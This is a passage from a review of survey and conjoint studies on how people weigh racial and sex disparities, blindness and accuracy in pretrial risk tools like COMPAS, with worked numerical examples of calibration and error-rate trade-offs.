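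They also note that wrongful detention took up two rows and crime only one. Lowering wrongful detention by a point for everyone means lowering both false positive rates, which has a combined coefficient of 0.014, compared with 0.011 for lowering crime by a point. By this comparison, respondents cared slightly more about wrongful detention than about crime.

Neither comparison shows how many crimes people would accept to avoid one wrongful detention, because the percentages have different denominators. Bansak and Paulson treat the crime rate as the false negative rate, which is, among people who would commit a crime if released, the share whom the decision-maker releases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released. A one-point increase in the crime rate means two more crimes, while a one-point increase in both false positive rates means eight more wrongful detentions.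 On these numbers, respondents gave a crime about three times the weight of a wrongful detention. But if they read the crime rate as a percentage of all 1,000 defendants, one point meant ten crimes, and they gave each crime less weight than a wrongful detention.

The profiles gave no base rate, so respondents couldn't have done this calculation properly. Research on criminal trials has tended to find that people would rather avoid a false conviction than a false acquittal, according to the review in Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*. The larger coefficient on crime is not evidence that people reverse this preference before trial.

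The comparison between the gap and the false positive rates is the more reliable part of the study, because both are on the same scale and the doubt about denominators matters less.

### Independent numbers and averages

Drawing the three numbers independently makes it possible to separate their effects. If profiles with a wide gap always had low crime, nobody could tell which of the two a respondent was reacting to.

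It also means that many of the choices involved no trade-off. With three independent numbers, one decision-maker will do better than the other on all three in about a quarter of pairs. A court choosing between two tools might have an option that is better on every measure, if one tool is more accurate. A court adjusting the cut-off of a single tool never does, because detaining fewer people lowers false positives but releases more people who go on to commit crimes. The profiles also left out predictive values, so respondents never had to choose between equal error rates and calibration.

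Another criticism, which applies to conjoint experiments in general, is that the usual estimate averages over people, so it mixes how many of them care about a feature with how strongly they care. If support fell by a full percentage point for each point of gap among one respondent in five, and the other four ignored the gap, the average would still be −0.002. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recounts a dispute among political scientists in which critics object that a small group with intense feelings can outweigh a majority with mild ones, and defenders reply that the average correctly describes how much a feature raises or lowers an option's share of choices. Both points are right, and −0.002 should not be taken as the view of a typical respondent. But if a large minority felt strongly about the gap, those feelings should have shown up among the 26% who ranked equality first, and they mostly didn't.

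### When the survey displays the disparity

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) showed participants the disparity in its own row. In their conjoint experiment, 1,975 people each made 12 choices about algorithms for lending, insurance and healthcare. One option, "equal treatment", left out characteristics such as race and sex but misclassified one group more often. The other, "equal impact", removed the disparity but was less accurate.

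Participants chose equal impact 53.5% of the time overall. The two features that most affected their choices were how much it reduced accuracy and how large a disparity it removed.

| Size in percentage points | Chose equal impact when it cost this much accuracy | Chose equal impact when the disparity was this large |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 47% |
| 10 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 39% | 61% |

Support fell by about 25 points when lost accuracy rose from 5 to 20 points, and it increased by 14 points when the disparity rose from 5 to 20 points. A point of accuracy therefore counted for a little under twice as much as a point of disparity. In the pretrial experiment, a point of crime counted for more than five times as much as a point of the gap. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one involves accuracy and the other crime, and a bank's mistakes differ from a court's. But we would expect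 this difference if people give a disparity more weight when they don't have to calculate it.

The wording of that row was unclear. Its description of women as "20% more likely to be misclassified than men", for example, didn't specify whether the errors helped or hurt them. Mourali and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on loans, with 594 people who had passed a comprehension test. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly denied loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly denied loans to 15 of every 100 qualified applicants in each group.

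Those numbers separate equality from total wrongful denials better than the pretrial profiles did. If there are as many qualified women as men, the two algorithms wrongly deny the same number of people, so the less accurate one must lend to more people who don't repay, which is the equivalent of releasing more people who commit crimes. The estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 83% when it lowered accuracy by 2 points, 68% at 5 points, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15. It also rose with the disparity, from 29% when the gap was 4 points to 73% when it was 20. Mourali and colleagues left out the answers for a 20-point accuracy loss because a typo in one version gave a wrongful denial rate of 917%.

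So people will pay something for equality itself, at least in lending, but their support falls quickly as the price rises.

The partisan split was also much wider than in the pretrial study. In the first experiment, the estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. Democrats mostly rejected it only when it lowered accuracy by 20 points, and Republicans were evenly divided only when it lowered accuracy by 5. Larger losses in accuracy reduced support by similar amounts in both parties. The parties differed mainly in their baseline support, although a larger disparity also affected Republicans' choices less than Democrats'.

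The names of the options may explain part of this split. "Equal treatment" and "equal impact" resemble the two sides of a long American argument about discrimination, and someone could choose by name without studying the numbers. Bansak and Paulson showed only rates, without labeling which decision-maker stood for equality, and found that the parties weighed those rates in similar ways. The wide split might therefore reflect disagreement about the two principles more than about particular results for defendants or borrowers.

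### Later studies

No later conjoint experiment in a court setting appears to have tested how people weigh racial gaps in error rates against crime. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev asked 1,213 American adults to evaluate proposals for algorithms in government programmes, but they studied features such as accuracy, transparency and oversight.

The prison-sentencing survey by Bosri and colleagues comes closer, though it was not a conjoint experiment. A large majority preferred accuracy to equal treatment, but the scenario limits how strongly this supports the pretrial result. The biased system gave shorter sentences to brunettes, and correcting this meant wrongly long sentences for low-risk prisoners. Participants imagined being one of the prisoners, so they were choosing between favouritism with no racial history and a risk of extra prison time for themselves. One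 explained that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", which suggests that the answer might change if the system gave longer sentences to Black prisoners.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons's plan for a British child protection experiment avoids the problem with denominators. Participants would learn that, in every 100 referrals, social workers alone wrongly close the cases of 10 at-risk children and wrongly investigate 10 safe ones. They would then choose between tools that reduce each number by 0 to 10 children. Each error would count as one child, so the answers could show directly how many needless investigations people would accept to protect one child at risk. A pretrial version could list crimes and wrongful detentions per 100 defendants, counting wrongful detentions separately for each racial group.

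## When ignoring race or sex makes a score unequal in another way

Blindness restricts a score's inputs, while calibration and equal error rates restrict its outputs. If sex helps predict reoffending even among people with the same record, a score that ignores sex generally can't be calibrated for both men and women. Surveys find strong support for blindness, especially to race, but much of that support weakens when people learn about its possible drawbacks.

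### A blind score for men and women

In an invented county, 1,600 men and 400 women are awaiting trial. Half of each group have a short criminal record and half have a long one.

| Record | Men who reoffend | Women who reoffend | Everyone who reoffends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 240 of 800, or 30% | 30 of 200, or 15% | 270 of 1,000, or 27% |
| Long | 400 of 800, or 50% | 60 of 200, or 30% | 460 of 1,000, or 46% |

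A tool that uses only a person's record can at best give the rates in the last column as scores. It gives a woman with a long record a score of 46%, although only 30% of such women reoffend. A court that detains everyone with a score above 40% will detain her and release a man with a short record, whose risk is also 30%.

No other blind score would be calibrated here. Men and women have the same mix of records, so any score based on records alone has the same average for both. But a calibrated score must have an average equal to each group's base rate, which is 40% for men and 22.5% for women.

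Adding sex as an input makes the score calibrated, but at the same 40% threshold it pulls the error rates apart.

| | Blind tool: men | Blind tool: women | Sex-specific tool: men | Sex-specific tool: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 30% | 50% | No positive predictions |
| False positive rate | 42% | 45% | 42% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 38% | 33% | 38% | 100% |

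The blind tool overstates women's risk but has nearly equal error rates for women and men. The sex-specific tool estimates women's risk accurately, but its error rates are less equal. Real groups also differ in their records, so the contrast will rarely be this clear.

The problem was fairly small in Kentucky, where *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) examined the violence score of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses neither race nor sex. The score was roughly calibrated for men and women, but men reoffended somewhat more often than women with the same score. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) therefore describes the tool as harsher on women.

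In the same Kentucky data, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same score, as Flores and colleagues had found in each COMPAS risk band. If a tool predicts rearrest, adding sex as an input would tend to lower women's scores, but adding race would tend to raise Black defendants' scores. Ignoring sex may therefore hurt women, while ignoring race may help Black defendants.

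Ignoring race can also hurt a minority. In a medical example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a race-blind model estimated a 1.15% risk of diabetes for some Asian patients, when close to 2% of such patients had it. The model would have recommended against screening them, although they could expect to benefit.

American law is more open to using sex than race. A government's classification of people by race must survive strict scrutiny, while a classification by sex must serve an important aim and be substantially related to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that COMPAS took his sex into account at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this did not violate due process, because its purpose was to make the predictions more accurate. The court did not decide whether it violated equal protection.

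### How one argument changed people's minds

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether people still want a tool to ignore race or sex if doing so might hurt the group it seems to protect. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 American adults, a sample representative by sex, age and ethnicity. Participants read about pretrial detention and a proposal to use risk tools in release decisions. Half considered whether a tool should use race, and the other half considered whether it should use sex.

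Among participants who got no further information, 90% of those asked about race preferred the blind tool, and 76% preferred it strongly. Of those asked about sex, 65% preferred the blind tool.

Other participants first read a short argument attributed to experts. In the race version, the argument was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three prior arrests are weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous than that a white man is. A race-blind tool would therefore overestimate Black men's risk. In the sex version, the argument was that women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release, so a sex-blind tool would overestimate women's risk.

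Nyarko and colleagues scored answers from −3 (strongly preferring the blind tool) to 3 (strongly preferring the one that used race or sex). The shares above imply an average a little below −2 for race among people who hadn't read the argument. Among people who had read it, answers averaged close to zero for both race and sex. The researchers concluded that these participants were largely ambivalent, but the average would also be close to zero if half strongly preferred one tool and half strongly preferred the other.

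Only 120 people in the main sample read an argument, about 60 for each version. The change was clear for race, but for sex the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Nyarko and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers and found shifts of similar size, which makes a chance result less likely.

A third set of participants saw numbers from a hypothetical study instead of an argument. The blind tool released 50 of every 100 defendants in each group. The race-specific tool released between 30 and 70 of every 100 Black defendants, and the more Black defendants it released, the fewer white defendants it released. Support for the race-specific tool grew with the number of Black defendants it released. But even at the highest number, support was lower than among participants who saw the experts' argument.

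Nyarko and colleagues suspect that people found the examples in the argument easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that the blind tool in the numerical version released Black and white defendants at equal rates, while in most conditions the race-specific tool did not. Someone who cared only about equal release rates would have chosen the blind tool, as would someone who objected to using race on principle.

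The written explanations also complicate the researchers' conclusion that many people value blindness for its results. Participants who chose the race-specific tool after reading the argument often said it would predict better, and only two clearly mentioned releasing more Black defendants. So some of the shift may have come from a desire for accurate scores, a goal closer to calibration than to equal outcomes.

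Nyarko and colleagues also think that people assume by default that a race-specific tool would lead to more Black defendants being detained. They infer this because participants who were told it would do so answered almost the same as those given no information. That is plausible, but three-quarters of the uninformed participants chose the most negative answer, so telling people this could not have lowered support much.

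When participants had to pick a reason for blindness, 25% of those given no further information chose the risk of worse outcomes for the disadvantaged group. The rest chose the principle that it is wrong to categorise people. The argument had a larger effect on those who cited outcomes, but it also persuaded some who cited the principle. The experiment shows that support for blindness is easy to weaken, but a counterargument might have restored it. Participants read none, such as the evidence from Kentucky that using race might raise Black defendants' scores.

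### Which inputs people accept

Whether people accept an input depends heavily on how it affects the predictions. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether each of nine facts from ProPublica's data was fair to use when estimating an offender's risk. The workers then said whether it would be fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated higher risk. These are the shares who answered "fair" for six of the nine facts.

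| Input | No further information | If it improves accuracy | If it raises Black people's risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Sex | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The share of workers who accepted using race doubled when it improved accuracy, though most still rejected it. The share who accepted using sex also doubled, to a narrow majority. Each worker answered all three questions, so some may have changed their answer because the new question seemed to call for a different one. No question combined the two effects, although adding race to a real tool could both improve accuracy and raise Black defendants' scores.

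In the first row, which matters most for equality, 83% of the workers thought it was fair to count prior offences even if doing so widened the racial gap. Many of them seem to have cared more about whether an input was relevant than whether it produced equal results.

Fewer people accepted race and sex as inputs in a 2025 survey than in 2016. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 Americans with university degrees which inputs a risk tool should use. Of these, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that attitudes have hardened since 2016, because the two samples differed and saying that a tool *should* use race is a stronger commitment than saying that doing so would be fair.

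That question came at the end of an experiment about a different idea, individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions. Participants saw 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. A model had rated one member of each pair low risk and the other high risk, and participants said whether the difference was fair. One group saw only criminal history, and each of the other groups also saw one of race, sex or age.

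| Information shown | Rated the difference fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a test of individual fairness should take account of age and sex but ignore race. They support including age with written comments and legal arguments. In 62% of the 66 comments that mentioned age, participants used it to justify the different predictions, for example because a younger person might be less mature. But participants who mentioned sex or race mostly disregarded it, so the experiment gives little support for treating the two differently.

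### Differences by politics and experience

Liberals and conservatives mostly agree on which inputs are least fair. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans to rate the fairness of eight inputs to a bail algorithm from 1 to 7. Every political group ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with the current charge and prior offences near the top and race and sex near the bottom. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, or about one point from end to end. Sex was the only input whose rating had no significant link to politics.

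Liberals and conservatives differ more over an input's consequences. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) asked 200 workers the same three questions in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. When an input made false predictions of reoffending more common for one racial group, acceptance of it fell much further among very liberal workers than among very conservative ones.

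Experience of the courts may also affect people's ratings. In the 2022 survey, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Only about 48 respondents had attended one, and the survey can't show that the hearing changed their views. Still, a sample with few such people could miss an objection that is common among them.

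### Correcting a score or favouring a group

Lima and colleagues found much less support for using group membership. Alongside their bail experiment, they ran one with 598 people about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews. Participants rated the algorithms' fairness from 0 to 6, and the table shows how far each alternative scored below the equal-treatment algorithm.

| Algorithm | Bail | Hiring |
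|---|---|---|
| Favours marginalised groups | 2.0 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Favours privileged groups | 2.2 points lower | 2.1 points lower |
| Treatment of groups not described | 1.1 points lower | 0.7 points lower |

In hiring, people saw a clear difference between the two kinds of favouritism. More liberal participants also showed more trust in and support for the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups.

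Lima and colleagues conclude that racial minorities in the bail experiment, and liberals in the hiring experiment, rated that algorithm as positively as the equal-treatment one, but their tables don't support this for fairness. If about a third of the bail participants were non-white, as in the two experiments together, non-white participants rated the equal-treatment algorithm about 1.4 points fairer, compared with 2.3 points among white participants. In hiring, even the most liberal participants rated it more than one point fairer.

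Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination by courts or employers. This had no significant effect on their ratings. Two paragraphs in Nyarko and colleagues' experiment had a large effect, perhaps because they described a mistake in the score rather than an injustice in society.

Yet participants in the two experiments could have been judging the same algorithm. If prior arrests overstate the risk of Black defendants and a tool uses race to correct for this, it will recommend release more often for Black defendants than for others with similar charges and records. That is almost exactly how Lima and colleagues described the algorithm that participants rejected. The sex-specific tool in the invented county also fits the description, since it releases women with long records and detains men with the same records. People's acceptance of such a tool may therefore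 depend on whether they hear that it corrects an error or that it favours a group.

The vignettes didn't name the marginalised groups, so participants had to decide whom the algorithm helped. When the researchers asked which groups came to mind, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities, 23.1% women or men, 15.6% people on low incomes and 12.8% LGBTQ+ people. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities, and liberals were more likely to do so than conservatives. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about these algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. This is plausible, but their main analysis shows only that support for the algorithm and the groups mentioned both vary with participants' background. It does not test whether people who named more groups were more likely to support the algorithm.

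### Wanting a blind model and equal results

Someone who wants a tool to leave out race and produce equal false positive rates has few options. COMPAS does not use race, but its false positive rates still differed widely between racial groups. Setting a different threshold for each group would close the gap, but then the decision would depend on race. Participants in Harrison and colleagues' experiment were split between a model that left race out and one that equalised false positive rates.

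Developers can drop other inputs while keeping the model blind to race and sex. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used ProPublica's data to train a model on every combination of the nine inputs. The most accurate model was right 68% of the time, but only 12% of workers had accepted all its inputs. A model that used only the number of prior offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% of workers had accepted that input. In the 2018 study, models whose inputs most people accepted also had smaller racial gaps in error rates.

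That looks like a way to have both with accuracy about five points lower, though weak models tend to have small gaps anyway. A model with no inputs makes the same prediction for everyone, so it has no gap, and it was still right 56% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also warn that their result depends on the widely accepted inputs having little correlation with race. Where police arrest one group more readily, prior offences could be both the most acceptable input and a major source of the gap.

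Nyarko and colleagues propose giving up strict blindness. A court would build one model with race or sex and one without, and use the first only if it benefited the disadvantaged group. This fits what many of their participants seemed to want, but it would not make scores calibrated for every group. If rearrest data looked like Kentucky's, the court would add sex because that lowers women's scores, and leave race out because adding it would raise Black defendants' scores. Black and white defendants with the same score of 40% would then still have somewhat different risks of rearrest.

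The proposal's legality was already uncertain when Nyarko and colleagues made it. They cited affirmative action in university admissions as the leading example of a race-conscious policy that had survived strict scrutiny, but courts have since banned it. Lima and colleagues think an algorithm that openly favoured marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States.

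## Why the studies disagree, and whether they posed the real conflict

The three main experiments had three different winners.

| Study | Criteria on offer | What participants saw | Question | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Demographic parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity, equal false negative rates | Pictures of ten defendants, with true outcomes and two algorithms' predictions | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | Demographic parity |
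| Harrison and colleagues | Equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, equal bail rates, no use of race (two at a time) | Bar charts of rates by race | Which model would you choose? | Equal false positive rates in three of twelve conditions, no clear winner in the other nine |
| Bansak and Paulson | Less crime, fewer false positives for white and for minority defendants, a smaller gap between the two | A table of three rates, without the gap | Which decision-maker do you prefer? | Less crime, with the gap last |

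Which definition of fairness people preferred depended partly on the options each study offered. None of the studies clearly asked people to choose between calibration and equal error rates, even though a score can't have both when base rates differ between groups.

### Why demographic parity won once and lost once

The first two studies contradict each other less than they appear to in the table. Srivastava and colleagues left equal false positive rates off their main list, so they did not test that criterion against demographic parity. Only Harrison and colleagues compared the two criteria directly, in one comparison of false positives with bail rates that roughly 80 people saw. Participants favored equal false positive rates in only one of its two versions.

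The wording "more discriminatory" probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. It does draw attention to how an algorithm treats groups, while a person choosing a model can consider anything. But Harrison and colleagues also asked how biased each model was, which is close to asking about discrimination. Participants significantly tended to call only one of the 24 models biased. That model had equal bail rates, which satisfies demographic parity, and a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. When participants explained why a model was biased, 43% of the explanations mentioned unequal false positive rates and 30% mentioned unequal bail rates, although both disparities appeared equally often in the survey.

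Harrison and colleagues suspect that the display explains the disagreement, because the pictures make predictions much easier to compare than error rates. Error rates can also change sharply with a single prediction when there are only ten people. If four of five men reoffend, only the fifth can be a false positive, so the men's false positive rate must be either 0% or 100%.

The bar charts showed participants the rates directly. They also labelled false positives "mistakenly denied bail", which implies an error, while the label for the other property, "probability of bail", is neutral. Both the chart and the wording of the label may have increased support for equal false positive rates.

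When Srivastava and colleagues gave participants the disparities in a menu, most of those in the crime scenario still made choices that matched demographic parity, which is evidence that the display isn't the whole explanation. But that menu left out false positive rates too.

Participants in the picture experiment also had to name one algorithm as more discriminatory, even if they thought the two were equally bad. In the three conditions where Harrison and colleagues found a preference, between a quarter and more than a third of participants were undecided. Undecided participants in the picture experiment might have chosen by counting predictions. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that demographic parity was the easiest criterion to see in the pictures and the strongest alternative was missing. The studies differed in too many ways to separate these causes.

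### Equal accuracy and equal false positive rates are compatible

Harrison and colleagues introduce their experiment by saying that a tool can't equalise both accuracy and false positive rates across groups, and they cite the two impossibility proofs. The proofs don't show this, because they concern calibration and predictive parity, not accuracy.

In a group with base rate p, the tool is wrong about a share FNR of the reoffenders and a share FPR of everyone else. Its accuracy is therefore

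Accuracy = 1 − p × FNR − (1 − p) × FPR

which rearranges to

Accuracy = 1 − FPR − p × (FNR − FPR)

If two groups have the same false positive rate (FPR), their accuracy is equal whenever p × (FNR − FPR) is equal, where p is a group's base rate and FNR is its false negative rate. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30% and the shared false positive rate is 20%, false negative rates of 32% and 40% make accuracy equal, because 0.5 × 12 and 0.3 × 20 both equal 6 percentage points. Accuracy in both groups is then 100 − 20 − 6, or 74%.

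The same result in counts, with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| Wrongly predicted not to reoffend | 160 of 500 | 120 of 300 |
| All wrong predictions | 260 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 340 of 440, or 77% | 180 of 320, or 56% |

A tool with equal accuracy across groups can also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them, if its false negative rate is the same as its false positive rate. A tool that misclassifies 26% of reoffenders and 26% of non-reoffenders is right 74% of the time in any group, whatever the base rate. It satisfies both equal accuracy and error-rate balance, but its positive predictive values still differ between the two groups, at 74% and 55%.

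The other two pairs of rates in the bail experiment are also compatible. Here is one way to satisfy each with the same base rates.

| Equal in both groups | False positive rates | False negative rates | Positive predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (20%) and share of positive predictions (38%) | 20% and 20% | 44% and 20% | 74% and 63% |
| Accuracy (74%) and share of positive predictions (40%) | 16% and 26% | 36% and 27% | 80% and 55% |

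None of these examples from Harrison and colleagues has equal predictive values, the property Northpointe defended. Participants still had to choose between two flawed models, so their answers are some evidence of which flaw people mind more. But the study didn't offer them a model without either flaw, although one was possible.

### The choice that COMPAS poses

ProPublica's counts can show how equalising false positive rates would have affected defendants in Broward County. If the county had withdrawn a random 22% of Black defendants' positive predictions and given positive predictions to a random 15% of the white defendants who didn't have one, both groups would have had a false positive rate of about 35%. Harrison and colleagues used that figure for their equal version.

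| | COMPAS: Black defendants | COMPAS: white defendants | Adjusted: Black defendants | Adjusted: white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 35% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

Accuracy falls by about four points in each group and stays nearly equal between them, but the gap in predictive value grows from 4 points to about 10. Nobody would recommend making the change at random. A county that moved the cut-offs instead would probably lose less accuracy, but the predictive values would still differ substantially between the groups.

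This is very different from the choice in the experiment, where the model with equal false positive rates was 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other. A participant who rejected that model because of the 26-point accuracy gap might have accepted the adjusted COMPAS. Another participant might have chosen the same model for its equal false positive rates but objected to the adjusted COMPAS after learning that its positive predictions were right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants.

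Harrison and colleagues nearly posed the real conflict by accident. The 61% they presented as COMPAS's accuracy was its positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that were right. If they had labelled it that way, one of their two models would have shown roughly what COMPAS does. The other model would still have needed realistic predictive values in place of the invented accuracies.

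### Whether the other two studies posed the conflict

Srivastava and colleagues showed true outcomes next to predictions, so the arithmetic behind the theorem held in every question. But participants didn't have to give anything up, because they only had to say which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, and one algorithm could be worse on several definitions at once. Harrison and colleagues also point out that the questions do not necessarily contain a trade-off.

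Srivastava and colleagues' smaller follow-up experiment, which dropped demographic parity, came closer to posing the real conflict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that when a score has only two levels, calibration amounts to equal predictive values, meaning that the groups have the same rate of reoffending among people labelled high risk, and the same rate among people labelled low risk. The follow-up's list included both requirements, along with equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so it offered both sides of the 2016 dispute. In the crime scenario, half of the 50 participants matched one of the two error rates, and nobody matched either of the predictive values.

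That is the best evidence from these studies on the real conflict, and it favours ProPublica's side, but it is limited. With 50 participants, a result of zero is compatible with a true share of up to about 7%. The other half of the participants matched none of the requirements, but they might have included people who wanted both predictive values to be equal, because the method looked for one requirement at a time.

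The participants' explanations also leave it unclear which definition of fairness they had in mind. Srivastava and colleagues quote a typical reason from the few people whose choices matched predictive parity in the main experiment: "White males are incorrectly labeled likely to reoffend more often". Someone who cared about false positive rates could have written the same sentence, because it doesn't specify whether to count the errors as a share of the people who did not reoffend or of the people labelled likely to.

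Bansak and Paulson varied the crime rate and the two false positive rates independently, which removed the conflict. A false positive rate describes people who would not commit a crime if released, while the crime rate, as they defined it, describes people who would, so any combination of the three numbers is possible whatever the base rates. Positive predictive values can differ between the groups even when a profile looks equal, with 30% in all three rows. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the tool misses 30% of future offenders in each group, those values are 70% and 50%.

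Reich and Vijaykumar point out that equal error rates make both positive and negative predictive values differ between groups, so a judge learns more from a prediction about one group than from the same prediction about the other. Respondents in the conjoint experiment saw no such drawback, yet they still gave equal error rates little weight.

Bansak and Paulson used only one definition of fairness because they thought it unlikely that ordinary respondents would know that several definitions exist and conflict. Their experiment instead tests the tension between equality and the total amount of crime and wrongful detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates for Broward County show that this tension is also real.

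### Whether anyone has asked about calibration

No published study appears to have asked lay people directly whether a risk score should mean the same thing in every group (calibration). Saha and colleagues tested whether people understood demographic parity and rules about equal error rates, but not calibration. Harrison and colleagues avoided more complex definitions of fairness because those are hard to explain briefly.

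The nearest attempt was an experiment on loans, described by Srivastava and colleagues, in which Saxena and colleagues asked people about three rules for treating individuals fairly. Participants preferred the rule that ties a person's chance of approval to the chance that this person is the best choice. Srivastava and colleagues consider this rule similar in essence to calibration, but the resemblance is loose. The rule governs how a lender should treat two people whose prospects are known, while calibration is about whether a score describes those prospects equally well in different groups.

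In Nyarko and colleagues' experiment on blindness, some participants turned against a race-blind criminal risk tool because it would overestimate Black men's risk. They seem to have objected to a score that meant different things for different people, but nobody told them that correcting it could make the error rates less equal.

Researchers could ask a fair question about calibration in plain language. Using the adjusted COMPAS figures, for example, they could ask whether a judge should accept that "high risk" means a 63% chance of rearrest for Black defendants and a 52% chance for white defendants, if this makes wrongful predictions equally common among people in each group who are not rearrested. But participants would have to distinguish a percentage of the people labeled high risk from a percentage of the people not rearrested, and the evidence on comprehension suggests that many would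 struggle.

### How well people understand the rates

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how people read the table of outcomes itself, called a confusion matrix in machine learning. They gave 102 Mechanical Turk workers a table of ProPublica's COMPAS data with the standard headings, such as "true positive" and "false positive". Of these workers, 98% had trouble with the terms. One asked what "true" meant: "Does it mean positive positive?"

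Just over half (54%) were also unsure which way to read the table. This matters because ProPublica and Northpointe read the same counts in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues tested both readings, asking what percentage of people who did not reoffend had been labelled high risk by the tool, and what percentage of people labelled high risk did not reoffend.

They then showed each of 483 people one of five displays of the data and asked 11 questions about it. Replacing the technical terms with descriptions such as "labeled high risk" significantly improved understanding. Of the other designs, which included a tree diagram and a bar chart, a flow chart helped most.

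The flow chart may not be neutral, however. Shen and colleagues designed it to lead from the prediction to the outcome, so a reader who starts with everyone labelled high risk and then sees how many reoffended is looking at Northpointe's measure. A chart that started with everyone who did not reoffend, and then showed how many of them had been labelled high risk, would present ProPublica's measure instead. Using either chart to explain the conflict could make the numbers clearer but also influence participants' answers.

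The three main studies handled the jargon differently. Harrison and colleagues replaced it with plain words. Bansak and Paulson kept the term "false positive rate" in their tables but included only respondents who had answered a question about what it meant. A correct answer shows that respondents could find the definition on the page, but they may have understood it less well by the tenth pair of profiles.

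Saha and colleagues found that people can follow some rules about errors nearly as well as demographic parity when the explanation uses words and pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the rule about false positives (unqualified applicants who got job offers) were only 0.05 lower than for demographic parity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that most people can understand false positive rates, and that calculating them from ten pictures was a bigger obstacle than the idea itself.

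People found the rule about qualified applicants who got no offer significantly harder. Rejecting a qualified applicant is the hiring mistake whose effect on the person is most like that of jailing a defendant who would have been harmless, since both deny someone something they should have had. But wrongful detention is a more familiar idea, so people may not have the same difficulty with a rule about court decisions.

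The test scores are rough. Saha and colleagues dropped questions whose answers didn't fit with the rest, keeping only four of the nine for the hardest rule. Participants' confidence that they understood a rule was unrelated to their scores, so asking people whether they have understood is a poor check. Some participants said they mixed the rule with their own ideas about fair hiring, and they scored lower than those who applied only the rule (0.47 against 0.58). People surveyed about a definition may therefore be judging a different one.

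Van Berkel and colleagues found that the display can change people's judgements of fairness as well as their understanding. They compared text with scatterplots and varied whether their 80 participants could see the true outcomes. They report that the display, the scenario, and participants' gender and education affected the ratings, but they don't list seeing the outcomes as an influence. That would fit the suspicion that many people in the picture experiment ignored the outcomes, though the participants here were rating single facts about a person rather than whole algorithms.

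The newer results from *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* and from Mourali and colleagues, who gave the disparity its own row, also suggest that the display affects people's responses. It is therefore hard to separate how much people prioritize equality from how visible a study makes it.

### When people know that the groups differ

The charts and tables in the bail and conjoint experiments gave no reason for the gaps between groups. Tong and colleagues tested whether a reason changes what people consider fair. Their 85 participants answered 28 questions about a system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7:

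- 88% accuracy for both races;
- 83% accuracy for both races;
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

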